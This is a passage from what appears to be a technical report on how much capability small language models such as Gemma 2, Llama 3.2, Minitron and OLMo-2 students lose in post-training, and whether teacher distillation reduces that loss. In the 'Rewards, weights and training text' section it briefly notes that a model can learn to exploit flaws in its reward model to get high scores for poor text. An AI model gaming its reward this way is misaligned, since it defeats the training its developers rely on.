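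An outside test of the Depth model supports this reading. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's base checkpoint with its own procedure on the Dolci dataset. The resulting model scored 23.9 on GSM8K, against 71.1 for NVIDIA's instruct version. The two teams may have scored the test differently, but a 47-point gap between models with the same starting weights suggests that most of the gain came from NVIDIA's post-training. The paper also suggests that strong performance may require curated data and alignment in several stages.

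### Tests by outside researchers

*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best independent comparison. It tested the base and instruct versions of 18 models on 21 datasets covering knowledge, commonsense, reading, logic and financial text, always with worked examples in the prompt. Where a dataset allowed several prompts or scoring methods, it used each model's best result, which is fairer to base models than using a single format.

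After post-training, the average score of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 43.2 to 45.4, that of Llama 3.2 3B from 53.6 to 55.6, and that of Gemma 2 9B from 57.6 to 58.2. Based on the dataset sizes that İrsoy and colleagues list, the standard error of a difference between two of these averages is at most about 0.55 points, so the Llama gains are around four standard errors and the Gemma gain about one. Losses can also be detected on these datasets, since Mistral 7B v0.1 fell by 3.3 points and Llama 2 70B by 3.9.

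For the two Llama models, this is better evidence for premise 1 than Meta's own card, though it shows smaller gains. The 1B model gains 2.2 points on average, compared with 17 on MMLU and 27 on ARC-Challenge in Meta's tables. İrsoy and colleagues included both tests among the 21, but averaging over so many tasks would dilute even a large gain on two of them.

Results on harder problems are less consistent. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 3B Llama model, presumably Llama 3.2 3B. Each version had 20 attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 29.0 for the base model to 67.2 for the instruction-tuned one. On MedCalc, which asks for clinical calculations such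 as dosages and risk scores, it fell from 62.1 to 28.9.

A loss of 33 points would seriously weaken premise 1, but the figure is hard to trust. Munjal and colleagues sampled from the instruct models at random but made the base models branch at the first token, which forces variety among the 20 attempts. The base scores also look wrong. In six of MedCalc's seven categories, the Llama base model has the same score, to two decimal places, as the base version of SmolLM-3B, an unrelated model. The Llama base model also outscores the 70B Llama base model by ten points. One of the two matching rows may well be a copying error.

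### Question formats

Google's explanation for Gemma 2's gains is that instruct models understand formatted questions better, while base models are sensitive to formatting. If so, some of the gain comes from handling the test format better rather than from greater capability.

Suppose a base model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". An MMLU-style question lists four cities, labels them A to D, and asks for a letter. The model has to connect the city to its label and give that letter the highest probability. A small base model may fail at this step even though the fact is in its weights. Post-training includes many questions with set answer formats and can teach this step, which raises the model's score without adding to its knowledge of capitals.

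Google measured how much format matters by running MMLU in 12 combinations of prompt and scoring method. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points for Gemma 2 2B, 0.9 for the 9B model and 1.0 for the 27B model, which is two to five times the sampling errors. The 9B and 27B models' gains of 1.0 point are about as large as the change from switching between ordinary formats, and the 2B model's gain of 3.9 points is less than two standard deviations. *Gemma 2* reports a standard deviation of 6.9 points for Mistral 7B, so a comparison that doesn't control for format could show a large loss for that model or none at all.

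The software that runs a test can also affect the score. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes several implementations of MMLU that gave the same models widely different scores and ranked them in different orders. Mixing figures from two laboratories can similarly change the result. NVIDIA lists Gemma 2 2B with a base score of 51.3, taken from Google, and an instruct score of 56.9 that it measured itself. Subtracting these gives a gain of 5.6 points, compared with 3.9 from Google's own two scores.

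Format can also put the instruct model at a disadvantage. Munjal and colleagues tested a 70B Llama model on GSM8K with no worked examples, and the instruct version scored 32.7 points below the base version. With eight examples, the gap was only 3.9 points, with the instruct version at 91.5 and the base version at 95.4. The sampling methods differed here too, but they can't explain why adding examples removed most of the gap. The grading program also matters. On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B's measured loss from post-training was 10.8 points with one grader and 0.8 with another, because the graders accepted different ways of writing a formula.

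The best protection against format effects is to test the base and post-trained versions in several formats and report the spread. Keeping each model's best format, as İrsoy and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because a base model may do badly in every format tested.

### Room to gain and room to lose

Equal changes in points are hard to compare between models with different base scores, because a model with a higher base score has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to lose.

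Whether Gemma 2 2B or 27B improved more on MBPP after post-training depends on the calculation used. The 2B model gained more points (6.4, against 4.8 for the 27B), but the 27B model had the larger relative reduction in failures. The 27B base model failed 37.4% of the problems, and post-training reduced its failures by 13%. The 2B base model failed 69.8%, and its failures fell by 9%.

Benchmarks can't show much capability loss when a model already scores close to guessing. Llama 3.2 1B's base score of 32.2 on MMLU is only seven points above guessing, so post-training could hardly have lowered it by ten points, whatever it did to the model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Gemma 2 2B's instruct version a score of 24.7 on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science on which guessing scores 25. A model at that level could lose all its knowledge of graduate science and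 score the same. Harder tests are therefore not necessarily better at detecting capability loss in small models.

This affects the main question because pretraining logit distillation raises the base score, by 7.4 points in Google's experiment. A distilled base model then has less to gain and more to lose in post-training than an ordinary one of the same size. Any difference between their capability costs might therefore come from their different base scores. The comparison of mid-trained students by He et al. had the same problem.

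Reporting $L$ and $G$ separately would help, because $L$ as a share of the base model's correct answers shows how much of its ability was lost. Even this measure overstates forgetting in a weak model on multiple-choice tests, because some of those correct answers are lucky guesses that the model would not repeat.

### What the tests leave out

Developers choose tests to suit the base or instruct version of a model, and few tests suit both. Google reports 17 benchmarks for the Gemma 2 base models but gives instruct scores on only two of them. The other 15 include HellaSwag, as well as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which ask factual questions without answer choices. Meta's English tables for Llama 3.2 list seven tests for the base models and 15 for the instruct models, with two in common. NVIDIA reports results on commonsense, summarization and truthfulness for its base models but not for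 the instruct versions.

Factual recall is the most worrying gap. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that even their largest models did not improve on TriviaQA when their other scores went up. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) found losses in newer models. It tested them on the areas of 100 places, such as lakes. Each model answered each question 8 to 12 times, and its most common answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

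| Model | Base, completing a sentence | Instruct, in chat format | Instruct, completing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 58 |

The last column shows that the instruct models did no better, or only slightly better, in their own chat format than as plain text completers. An awkward prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the losses, which makes this comparison more convincing than most. But with 100 questions, the standard error of the difference for Gemma 2 27B is about 6.6 points, so its loss of 8 could be chance, though Gemma 3's losses of 29 and 35 are too large for that. Khalil and Mourad also chose the best wording for each model on the same 100 questions they scored, which makes all the figures slightly too high.

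The study also measured the share of questions for which at least one sample contained the right answer. That share fell from 95% to 69% for Gemma 3 27B and from 82% to 77% for Gemma 2 27B. The newer model had almost stopped producing many correct answers, while the older one mostly still produced them. The study did not include the small Gemma 2 models, Llama 3.2 or Minitron. MN-Minitron-8B is derived from Mistral NeMo, but NVIDIA pruned the base version and aligned it separately, so NeMo's result doesn't carry over.

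The accuracy scores in the developers' tables also don't measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. If a base model and an instruct model both get 70 of 100 questions right, the capability cost is zero, even if the base model gives its answers an average probability of 0.7 and the instruct model gives them 0.95. In that case, the instruct model's probabilities would be much less useful as a warning of mistakes.

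A loss of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is also easy to miss, because developers often remove the examples when they test instruct models, as Meta did on ARC-Challenge and NVIDIA did on GSM8K. İrsoy and colleagues kept the examples in and found no net loss of this ability in Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2 9B.

These results therefore support Premise 1 reasonably well for multiple-choice questions, programming and learning from examples. None of them measures free recall in the small models, and the larger and newer models lost the most on recall.

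### Comparing costs at equal alignment

A model may lose little capability in post-training because post-training barely changed it. A small loss is therefore impressive only if the model also became a good assistant, and a comparison of two recipes has to account for how much alignment each achieved.

İrsoy and colleagues show how much this can matter. They blended the weights of each base model with those of its instruct version:

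$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

At $\lambda=0$ the blend is the base model, at $\lambda=1$ it is the instruct model, and values in between act as smaller amounts of the same post-training. The researchers tested nine values of $\lambda$ on their 21 datasets. They also measured how often a judge model preferred each blend's responses to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions.

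| Model | Base | Best blend | Instruct | Best blend's change in AlpacaEval win rate, compared with the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 45.9 (λ = 5/8) | 45.4 | −8.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 | 57.2 (λ = 5/8) | 55.6 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 59.6 (λ = 4/8) | 58.2 | −6.5 points |

Each model's score rises at first and then falls as the dose increases. Gemma 2 9B has a cost of −2.0 at half strength and −0.6 at full strength. If one developer had released the half-strength model and another the full-strength one, the first developer's recipe would have seemed to preserve capability better, even though the two models differed only in dose. The best blend is chosen from nine scored on the same datasets, so its lead is probably a little inflated, but in 17 of the 18 models some blend beat both the base and the instruct version.

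The table also shows that a model with a negative cost can still have lost points on the path from base to instruct. Llama 3.2 3B gained 2.0 points in post-training overall, but it scores 1.6 points below a milder version of itself, so its score fell in the last part of that path. Comparing only the base and instruct models would not reveal this drop.

The released models differ widely in how well they follow instructions. On IFEval, Llama 3.2 1B scores 59.5 and the 3B model 77.4 in Meta's tests. In NVIDIA's tests, Gemma 2 2B scores 64.5, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth 66.8, Minitron 4B 75.3, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width 79.5 and MN-Minitron-8B 84.4. The Width model is the only one whose MMLU score fell after post-training, but it follows instructions best among the 4B models. One pair of scores can't establish a trade-off, but ranking the 4B models by capability loss alone would penalize the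 Width model for a loss that may have come with better alignment.

The comparison also depends on how alignment is measured. The Width model beats Gemma 2 2B by 15 points on IFEval, but Gemma 2 2B leads by 7.44 to 6.88 on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations out of ten. Because two recipes that match on one test can be far apart on the other, a fair comparison of the capability lost in post-training requires specifying which behaviour is held equal.

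## What comparisons between released models can and cannot show

Premise 3 was that small models with direct alignment have a higher capability cost. It is hard to test this by comparing such models with Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron, because developers that distil in pretraining seem to distil in post-training too. We can still use released models to answer some narrower questions, such as whether a low capability cost requires pretraining distillation.

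### Four models instead of two

Let $P$ be 1 for a model that learned by pretraining logit distillation and 0 for one that learned by ordinary next-token training. Let $A$ be 1 if its alignment was distilled and 0 if it was direct. A two-by-two comparison needs one model for each of the four combinations, alike in every other way. The capability cost of each is

$$C(P,A)=B(P)-I(P,A)$$

where $B$ is the base model's score and $I$ is the instruct model's. The base score depends only on $P$, because alignment comes later.

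The effect of distilling the alignment is the amount by which it lowers the cost:

$$E_A(P)=C(P,0)-C(P,1)=[B(P)-I(P,0)]-[B(P)-I(P,1)]=I(P,1)-I(P,0)$$

Researchers who align one base model in two ways can compare the final scores without testing the base model, because its score cancels out when the change from one method is subtracted from the change from the other. This also avoids the problem of finding a question format that suits the base model.

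The effect of pretraining distillation is less simple, because it changes the base model:

$$E_P(A)=C(0,A)-C(1,A)=[I(1,A)-I(0,A)]-[B(1)-B(0)]$$

In Google's test with 2B models, the base model scored 67.7 when pretrained with distillation and 60.3 without it. Suppose both had then reached 70 after the same post-training. Their capability costs, measured as the base score minus the final score, would be −2.3 and −9.7. Pretraining distillation would appear to raise the cost by 7.4 points, even though the finished models were equally good. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 1B model, whose gains from distillation in mid-training did not last through post-training.

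Any comparison between different base models has this problem, even if it is meant to measure the effect of alignment. If one developer uses alignment distillation and another aligns its model directly, the difference between the two models' capability losses also includes the difference between their base scores.

The following scores are invented to show how the four models fit together.

| | Base score | Instruct score, direct alignment | Instruct score, distilled alignment | Cost, direct | Cost, distilled |
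|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining distillation | 50 | 44 | 47 | 6 | 3 |
| With pretraining distillation | 57 | 54 | 56 | 3 | 1 |

Distilling the alignment saves 3 points without pretraining distillation and 2 points with it. Pretraining distillation likewise saves 3 points under direct alignment and 2 under distilled alignment. Each method does less when the other is already there, and the interaction measures this overlap:

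$$E_A(0)-E_A(1)=C(0,0)-C(0,1)-C(1,0)+C(1,1)=6-3-3+1=1$$

The model with neither kind of distillation has a capability cost of 6, and the model with both has a cost of 1. If we start from the first model and add one kind of distillation at a time, whichever we add first accounts for 3 points of the 5-point gap and the other accounts for 2. Both orders give a correct calculation, so there is no single answer here to how much of the gap alignment distillation explains. Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 points to each kind, but that is only a convention.

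Someone who sees only the model with neither kind of distillation and the model with both knows much less. Those two models could have the same capability costs of 6 and 1 if distilled alignment alone gave a cost of 1 and pretraining distillation alone gave a cost of 6. Distilled alignment would then deserve all the credit. It would deserve none if it gave a cost of 6 alone and pretraining distillation gave a cost of 1 alone.

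### What Gemma 2 27B adds

Gemma 2 27B is the most useful released comparison. Google pretrained it without a teacher, then apparently gave it the same post-training as the 2B and 9B models. Its MMLU score rose by 1.0 point, the same as the 9B model's, and its MBPP score rose by 4.8 points, compared with 6.8 for the 9B model. The two models' errors also fell by similar percentages, 3.5% for the 9B model and 4.0% for the 27B model on MMLU, and 14% and 13% on MBPP.

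This is enough to reject the strong claim that a model must be distilled in pretraining to show no measured loss on these tests after post-training, at least at 27 billion parameters.

This comparison is weaker evidence that pretraining distillation makes no difference. The two models' capability losses from post-training differ by 0.0 points on MMLU (standard error 0.7) and 2.0 points on MBPP (standard error 4.3). If the models were otherwise alike, the MMLU result would be consistent with an effect of up to about 1.5 points in either direction. On MBPP, pretraining distillation could have reduced the loss by up to 10 points or increased it by up to 6.

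The 27B model did well without pretraining distillation, but that doesn't show that its distilled alignment was the reason. *Gemma 2* describes a recipe that gave all three sizes partly distilled alignment, so the family supplies only $C(0,1)$ and $C(1,1)$. Calculating the effect of alignment distillation also requires $C(0,0)$ or $C(1,0)$, and Google released no directly aligned Gemma 2.

The 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models both score 1.0 point higher on MMLU after post-training. Direct alignment might have lowered their scores by 4 points, in which case distillation accounts for a 5-point difference, or it might have produced the same 1.0-point gain, in which case distillation made no difference. Google's scores fit both possibilities equally well, and testing more Gemma 2 models of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

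### Is the 27B model too different to compare?

The 27B model is also about three times the size of the 9B model, and it trained on more tokens in total but fewer per parameter. Google trained the 2B model on about 990 tokens per parameter, the 9B model on 960 and the 27B model on 500, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary.

These differences could hide a real effect. Bai and colleagues found that alignment reduced capability less in large models than in small ones. If size protected the 27B model while the lack of a pretraining teacher hurt it, the two effects could cancel and make its capability loss look the same as the 9B model's.

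Gemma 3 allows a partial check because Google distilled every size in pretraining. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* includes MBPP scores for base and instruct models, both tested with three worked examples.

| Model | Pretraining distillation | Base MBPP | Instruct MBPP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 52.4 | 59.2 | −6.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 62.6 | 67.4 | −4.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 46.0 | 63.2 | −17.2 |
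| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 60.4 | 73.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 65.6 | 74.4 | −8.8 |

The measured cost does seem to rise with model size, which is the opposite of what the objection needs. The larger Gemma 3 models gained less, probably because they had fewer failures left to fix. The cost rose by 3.8 points between the 12B and 27B models. It rose by 2.0 points between Gemma 2 9B and 27B, even though that step also removed the pretraining teacher. If removing the teacher did serious damage, the rise should have been larger in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 3. But the difference between the two rises has a standard error of about 6 points, so this comparison could only have detected a very large effect.

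The two 27B models can also be compared directly, since they are nearly the same size and Google trained them on similar amounts of data (13 trillion tokens for Gemma 2 and 14 trillion for Gemma 3). On MBPP, the capability cost of post-training is 4.0 points lower for Gemma 3, the distilled model, with a standard error of 4.2. The difference falls to 2.2 points if one uses the base score for Gemma 2 27B in the Gemma 3 report, which is 60.8 instead of 62.6.

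Google also changed much more than the pretraining target. Gemma 3 was trained on images and more multilingual text, handles much longer inputs, and has a somewhat different architecture. Its post-training used both distillation from a large instruct model and reinforcement learning, and some of the rewards came from running the model's code. Those rewards alone could explain a bigger gain on a programming test.

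On other abilities, the distilled 27B model did worse. In Khalil and Mourad's recall test, Gemma 3 27B lost 21 points more than Gemma 2 27B, a difference of more than two standard errors. Gemma 3's instruct versions also scored lower than its base versions on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs. With 128,000-token inputs, the 12B model fell from 80.7 to 57.1 and the 27B model from 72.9 to 66.0. Google doesn't say whether it gave both versions the same prompts, so format may explain part of the drop. Still, Gemma 3 had both kinds of distillation, and these results make it hard to argue that the combination reliably prevents capability loss.

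The Gemma 3 report gives Gemma 2's instruct models scores of 20.1, 40.2 and 51.8 on the programming test HumanEval. These are exactly the base models' scores in *Gemma 2*, so subtracting one set from the other gives a capability loss of zero at every size. The instruct figures are almost certainly a copying error, and anyone repeating these calculations should leave out that row.

### Looking for the missing models

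The most valuable addition would be a model distilled in pretraining but aligned without distillation, since it could be compared with Gemma 2 9B. No such model seems to have been released, perhaps because a developer with a large model to use as a teacher in pretraining has little reason not to use it in post-training too.

*Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral's small models were distilled from Mistral Small 3.1 in pretraining and from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1 in post-training. Mistral also tried the stronger Mistral Medium 3 as the pretraining teacher, but it produced worse students than Small 3.1 did. The best teacher therefore differed between the two stages, which is a good reason to treat pretraining and post-training distillation as separate factors. But the released models had both, so, like Gemma 2 9B, they can't help separate the effects.

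The nearest substitutes for the missing model come from experiments. He et al. distilled a 1B model during mid-training, then put it through SFT, DPO and two stages of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They were comparing kinds of mid-training, so they didn't vary the alignment.

AMD's Instella-3B is a candidate for a model with distilled alignment but no pretraining distillation, and it is much closer in size to the small Gemma 2 models than Gemma 2 27B is. *Instella* (2025) describes SFT on 2.3 million instruction–response pairs from public collections, many of them written by larger models, followed by DPO on preference data assembled for another model, which has 7B parameters. One of the SFT collections is the auxiliary training set for MMLU, so a rise in Instella's MMLU score after post-training might reflect training on similar questions. Instella's pretraining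 data and architecture also differ from Gemma 2's, so comparing the two would mix the effect of the pretraining teacher with the effects of these differences and of the post-training data.

A small model with neither kind of distillation is also hard to find. The experiment in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* comes fairly close. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, which had ordinary pretraining, on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They then used rejection sampling, with 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts in every round.

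The first step was alignment distillation and the second was direct alignment. The measured cost covers only the second step, from the fine-tuned model to the final one. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily got worse, while commonsense improved at first and then declined. This is evidence that direct alignment can damage a small model. It doesn't show that alignment distillation would have done less damage, because no matching model was trained further on ChatGPT's responses until it was equally well aligned.

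The table places the models by their main form of alignment. Most also had some preference training or reinforcement learning.

| | Distilled alignment | Direct alignment |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining distillation | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3, Ministral 3, Minitron 4B, probably Llama 3.2 | No released model found |
| Without pretraining distillation | Gemma 2 27B, Instella-3B | No clean example; OpenLLaMA-3B is close, but only after distilled SFT |

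Google's encoder–decoder models, which use one network to read the input and another to write the output, look like another way to isolate the effect of pretraining distillation. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025), Google converted Gemma 2 models to this design, trained one group further with a teacher and another without, and tested both groups before and after instruction tuning.

However, the groups were also trained on different tasks. The first learned to continue a text from its opening, while the second used a method called UL2, which includes filling in missing passages. Both groups started from Gemma 2's weights, so the models in both groups that were built from the 2B and 9B versions had already been distilled.

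*T5Gemma 2* (2025), which did the same with Gemma 3, separates the teacher's effect from the training task's by comparing UL2 with and without distillation. Distillation added only about 0.4 points on average for the model with a 1B encoder and a 1B decoder, and Google dropped it because of the overhead of loading the teacher's data. The original Gemma 2 test found a gain of 7.4 points, but its student was trained from scratch. A model that has already learned from a teacher may have less to gain from another round, so the small difference doesn't show what Gemma 3 would have been like without distillation.

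### Other changes made at the same time

If the developers also changed other parts of the training recipe, even a full set of four released models would not show whether alignment distillation lowered the capability cost. Several such changes could lower that cost without any teacher model.

#### Model averaging

Averaging the weights of two versions of a model is the best-supported alternative. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* averaged the weights from before and after RLHF, much as İrsoy and colleagues did with base and instruct models. It compared this with several other ways to prevent forgetting, including stopping early, penalizing large weight changes and mixing in pretraining text.

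In this experiment, averaging preserved more capability for a given reward than nearly all the alternatives, including a form of distillation that required the model to keep its probabilities close to those it gave before RLHF. The teacher in that distillation, however, was an earlier version of the same model, used to prevent change.

A refined version of the method, which blends different layers in different ratios, raised the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr's reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate on an AlpacaEval test from 8.1% to 9.3%. These improvements are small, but so is the 1.0-point MMLU gain of Gemma 2 9B that needs explaining.

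Google used averaging for Gemma 2, though it's unclear exactly how. *Gemma 2* mentions averaging models from runs with different settings, and for this it cites Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, who worked with a 7B Gemma model. Their method has three parts:

1. It trains several copies of the fine-tuned model separately with reinforcement learning. Each copy pays a penalty for moving away from a running average of its own weights.
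2. It merges the copies into one model.
3. It moves the merged model part of the way back toward the starting weights, to recover features learned in pretraining.

The procedure can then repeat from the new starting point. The third part gives up some reward to reduce forgetting. Google's description of Gemma 2 matches the second part, but Google doesn't say whether it used the third. It also mentions averaging "the models obtained after each phase". If that means blending the SFT model with the RLHF model, Gemma 2 received much the same treatment as OpenLLaMA-3B. Averaging could then be much of the reason Gemma 2 lost little capability in post-training at all three sizes.

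Weight averaging doesn't guarantee a low capability cost either. Google used an improved version of WARP to post-train Gemma 3, but the model still lost far more factual recall than Gemma 2 27B.

#### Rewards, weights and training text

Gemma 2's reward model was about ten times the size of the model it scored. Ramé and colleagues note that a language model can learn to exploit mistakes in its reward model, producing long-winded or badly written text that still gets a high score. A larger reward model may be harder to exploit, in which case RLHF would do less damage. Google didn't test a smaller one, so this remains a plausible guess.

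Llama 3.2 and Minitron also inherited weights through pruning, which Gemma 2 apparently did not, and Llama 3.2 trained on up to nearly 100 times as many tokens as Minitron 4B. If these families had different capability costs, the pruning and the amount of training would be as reasonable an explanation as the alignment.

The label "without pretraining distillation" is also imprecise. Web pages collected in recent years contain text written by chatbots, and a model trained on that text learns to reproduce a larger model's words. This is close to SFT on teacher responses, though it isn't logit distillation because the target is one-hot. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data for safety and quality but doesn't report how much of it came from other models. Gemma 2 27B may therefore have learned something from a teacher in pretraining, which would make it look more like the 9B model and hide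 part of any difference due to distillation.

Newer recipes combine more methods. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes post-training that begins with distillation on a teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, then adds DPO and alternates SFT with reinforcement learning. Its developers also averaged checkpoints to balance new capabilities against behaviour the model had already learned. If Limite 1B kept its capabilities well, post-training alone would offer at least three possible explanations.

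Adding averaging, a large reward model, pruning, longer training and teacher-written web text to the two kinds of distillation makes seven factors. Even if each were simply present or absent, there would be $2^7=128$ possible recipes. If the factors never interacted, eight well-chosen models could be enough to estimate all seven effects. The released models aren't well chosen, because developers tend to adopt several of the methods together and almost none leave out distilled alignment.

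Aligning one base model in two ways removes much of the difficulty, because both versions then have the same size, inherited weights, training length and pretraining text. Researchers still have to keep the averaging and any reward model the same, but they control both during post-training.

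## Experiments that keep post-training fixed and vary the distillation before it

The rival explanation for a low capability cost is that learning from a teacher before post-training protects a small model, however its developers then align it. Testing this requires giving identical post-training to base models that differ only in whether they had a teacher. The closest experiment is by He and colleagues, who in September 2026 published scores for each of their models after every post-training stage. Most of the distilled models lost less on MMLU than the model trained without a teacher, but the distilled models lost more on several other tests.

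### The students and their training

The experiment starts from OLMo-2 1B, an Allen Institute for AI model with public checkpoints, data and training recipes. The model had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. He et al. mid-trained copies of it on another 60 billion tokens of web text, instruction data, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange.

One copy was trained on the ordinary next-token target. The distilled copies used a blended loss that gave equal weight to the next-token target and the KL divergence between teacher and student ($\alpha=0.5$, temperature 2). Some used forward KL, the divergence from the tea example, and others used reverse KL, which is common in on-policy distillation. A third method, switch distillation, which He and colleagues invented, applies reverse KL only to the 20% of tokens where the teacher's predictions are most certain and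 uses the next-token target for the rest. The teachers were the 7B and 13B instruct versions of OLMo-2.

Every student then went through OLMo-2 1B's post-training pipeline of SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. He and colleagues kept the official settings except for the SFT learning rate, which they lowered because they had found that students forgot facts mostly during SFT. The lower rate made reasoning slightly weaker, but the official one would probably have caused larger losses of factual recall.

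No teacher supplied probabilities during post-training. He and colleagues don't describe who wrote the SFT responses, so it's unclear whether the students' alignment counts as distilled or direct in this report's terms. But every student was aligned the same way, so the experiment can estimate how earlier distillation affects the capability cost under one kind of alignment.

### MMLU, stage by stage

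| Mid-training method | After mid-training | After SFT | After DPO | After first RL round | After second RL round | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 43.6 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 | 11.3 |
| Forward KL, 7B teacher | 49.5 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 7.3 |
| Reverse KL, 7B teacher | 50.1 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 45.3 | 46.2 | 3.9 |
| Switch, 7B teacher | 51.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 48.1 | 3.5 |
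| Forward KL, 13B teacher | 47.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 11.4 |
| Reverse KL, 13B teacher | 48.4 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 10.2 |
| Switch, 13B teacher | 48.5 | 48.0 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 43.1 | 5.4 |

With the 7B teacher, the distilled students scored higher than the next-token student before post-training and still lost less during it. Their smaller drop therefore can't come from having less to lose, which was the problem with comparing different base models in the previous section. During post-training, the forward-KL student's lead over the next-token student grew from 5.9 points to 9.9, and the reverse-KL student's from 6.5 to 13.9. If the scores cover all 14,042 MMLU questions, the standard error of the difference between two students' drops is at most about 0.8 points, so the choice of test questions doesn't explain either result.

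Distilling from the 13B teacher helped much less. The forward-KL student lost 11.4 points, as many as the next-token student, which had no teacher. Distillation looks a little better if we count only points above the 25 that guessing would earn. By that measure, the next-token student lost 61% of its above-chance score, while the forward-KL student lost 51% with the 13B teacher and 30% with the 7B teacher. Still, distillation was clearly not enough by itself to keep the loss small.

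Most of the loss came in the first round of reinforcement learning, which lowered the next-token student's score by 10.0 points and the scores of the distilled students in the table by between 2.8 and 11.6. The scores after DPO are probably a better guide to Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron, because none of their developers reports this kind of training for them. Google used a reward model, Meta used DPO and NVIDIA used RPO.

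At that point the next-token student had lost 2.5 points, while the six distilled students, across both teachers, had lost between 0.3 and 1.6. The distilled students had therefore lost 0.9 to 2.2 points less, but only the two largest differences exceed two standard errors. The effect is small, but so is Gemma 2 9B's gain on MMLU.

The drop in the first reinforcement learning round is also strange. The next-token student's MMLU score fell from 41.1 to 31.1, but its score rose from 50.3 to 52.3 on ARC-Challenge, another multiple-choice test, and by half a point on the harder MMLU-Pro. If the student had lost a great deal of knowledge, or its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, those scores should have fallen too.

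Part of the drop may therefore be specific to the way MMLU presents its questions. Before mid-training, the OLMo-2 checkpoint scored 26.9 on MMLU, barely better than guessing, but 52.5 on TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answers itself. It could evidently produce many facts that it couldn't use on a multiple-choice test. Mid-training added most of its ability to use them there, and reinforcement learning may have disturbed that ability on MMLU but not on other tests. He et al. don't investigate the drop.

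### Costs on other tests

The table gives capability costs, so negative numbers are gains. The averages come from the published scores before and after post-training. The five other multiple-choice tests are MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, WinoGrande and AGIEval. Factual recall is the average over three tests without answer choices: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

| | Next-token | Forward KL, 7B | Reverse KL, 7B | Forward KL, 13B | Reverse KL, 13B |
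|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 11.3 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Five other multiple-choice tests | −0.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Factual recall | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | −2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| GSM8K | −26.6 | −18.4 | −11.7 | −19.4 | −15.9 |

On the five other multiple-choice tests, the next-token student and the two students with a 7B teacher rank in the reverse of their MMLU order. The largest single loss was on OpenBookQA, a science test, where the reverse-KL student fell from 62.8 to 53.0 while the next-token student rose from 51.8 to 52.4. Even with MMLU included, the average loss over all six tests is 1.7 points for the next-token student, 2.4 for forward KL and 3.3 for reverse KL. Using ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA instead of MMLU would have led to the conclusion that distillation makes a model more fragile.

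Here the different starting points probably do explain much of the pattern. The 7B teacher's forward-KL and reverse-KL students started about six points higher on those five tests and finished three to four points higher. The distilled students therefore show a higher capability cost on some tests and a lower one on others, but their final scores are mostly higher.

#### Factual recall

Recall deserves more attention because the developers of the small models published no matched scores for it. The next-token student lost 2.8 points on recall, more than any distilled student, but the scores before mid-training change the interpretation of that difference.

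| | Before mid-training | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 27.2 | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| Forward KL, 7B teacher | 27.2 | 29.0 | 27.4 |
| Reverse KL, 7B teacher | 27.2 | 28.5 | 27.2 |
| Forward KL, 13B teacher | 27.2 | 29.0 | 28.4 |
| Reverse KL, 13B teacher | 27.2 | 28.6 | 28.0 |

Post-training returned the next-token student and the students with a 7B teacher almost to where they had been before mid-training. The next-token student lost the most because mid-training had improved it the most. The smaller losses of the 7B teacher's students are therefore weak evidence that distillation protects factual recall.

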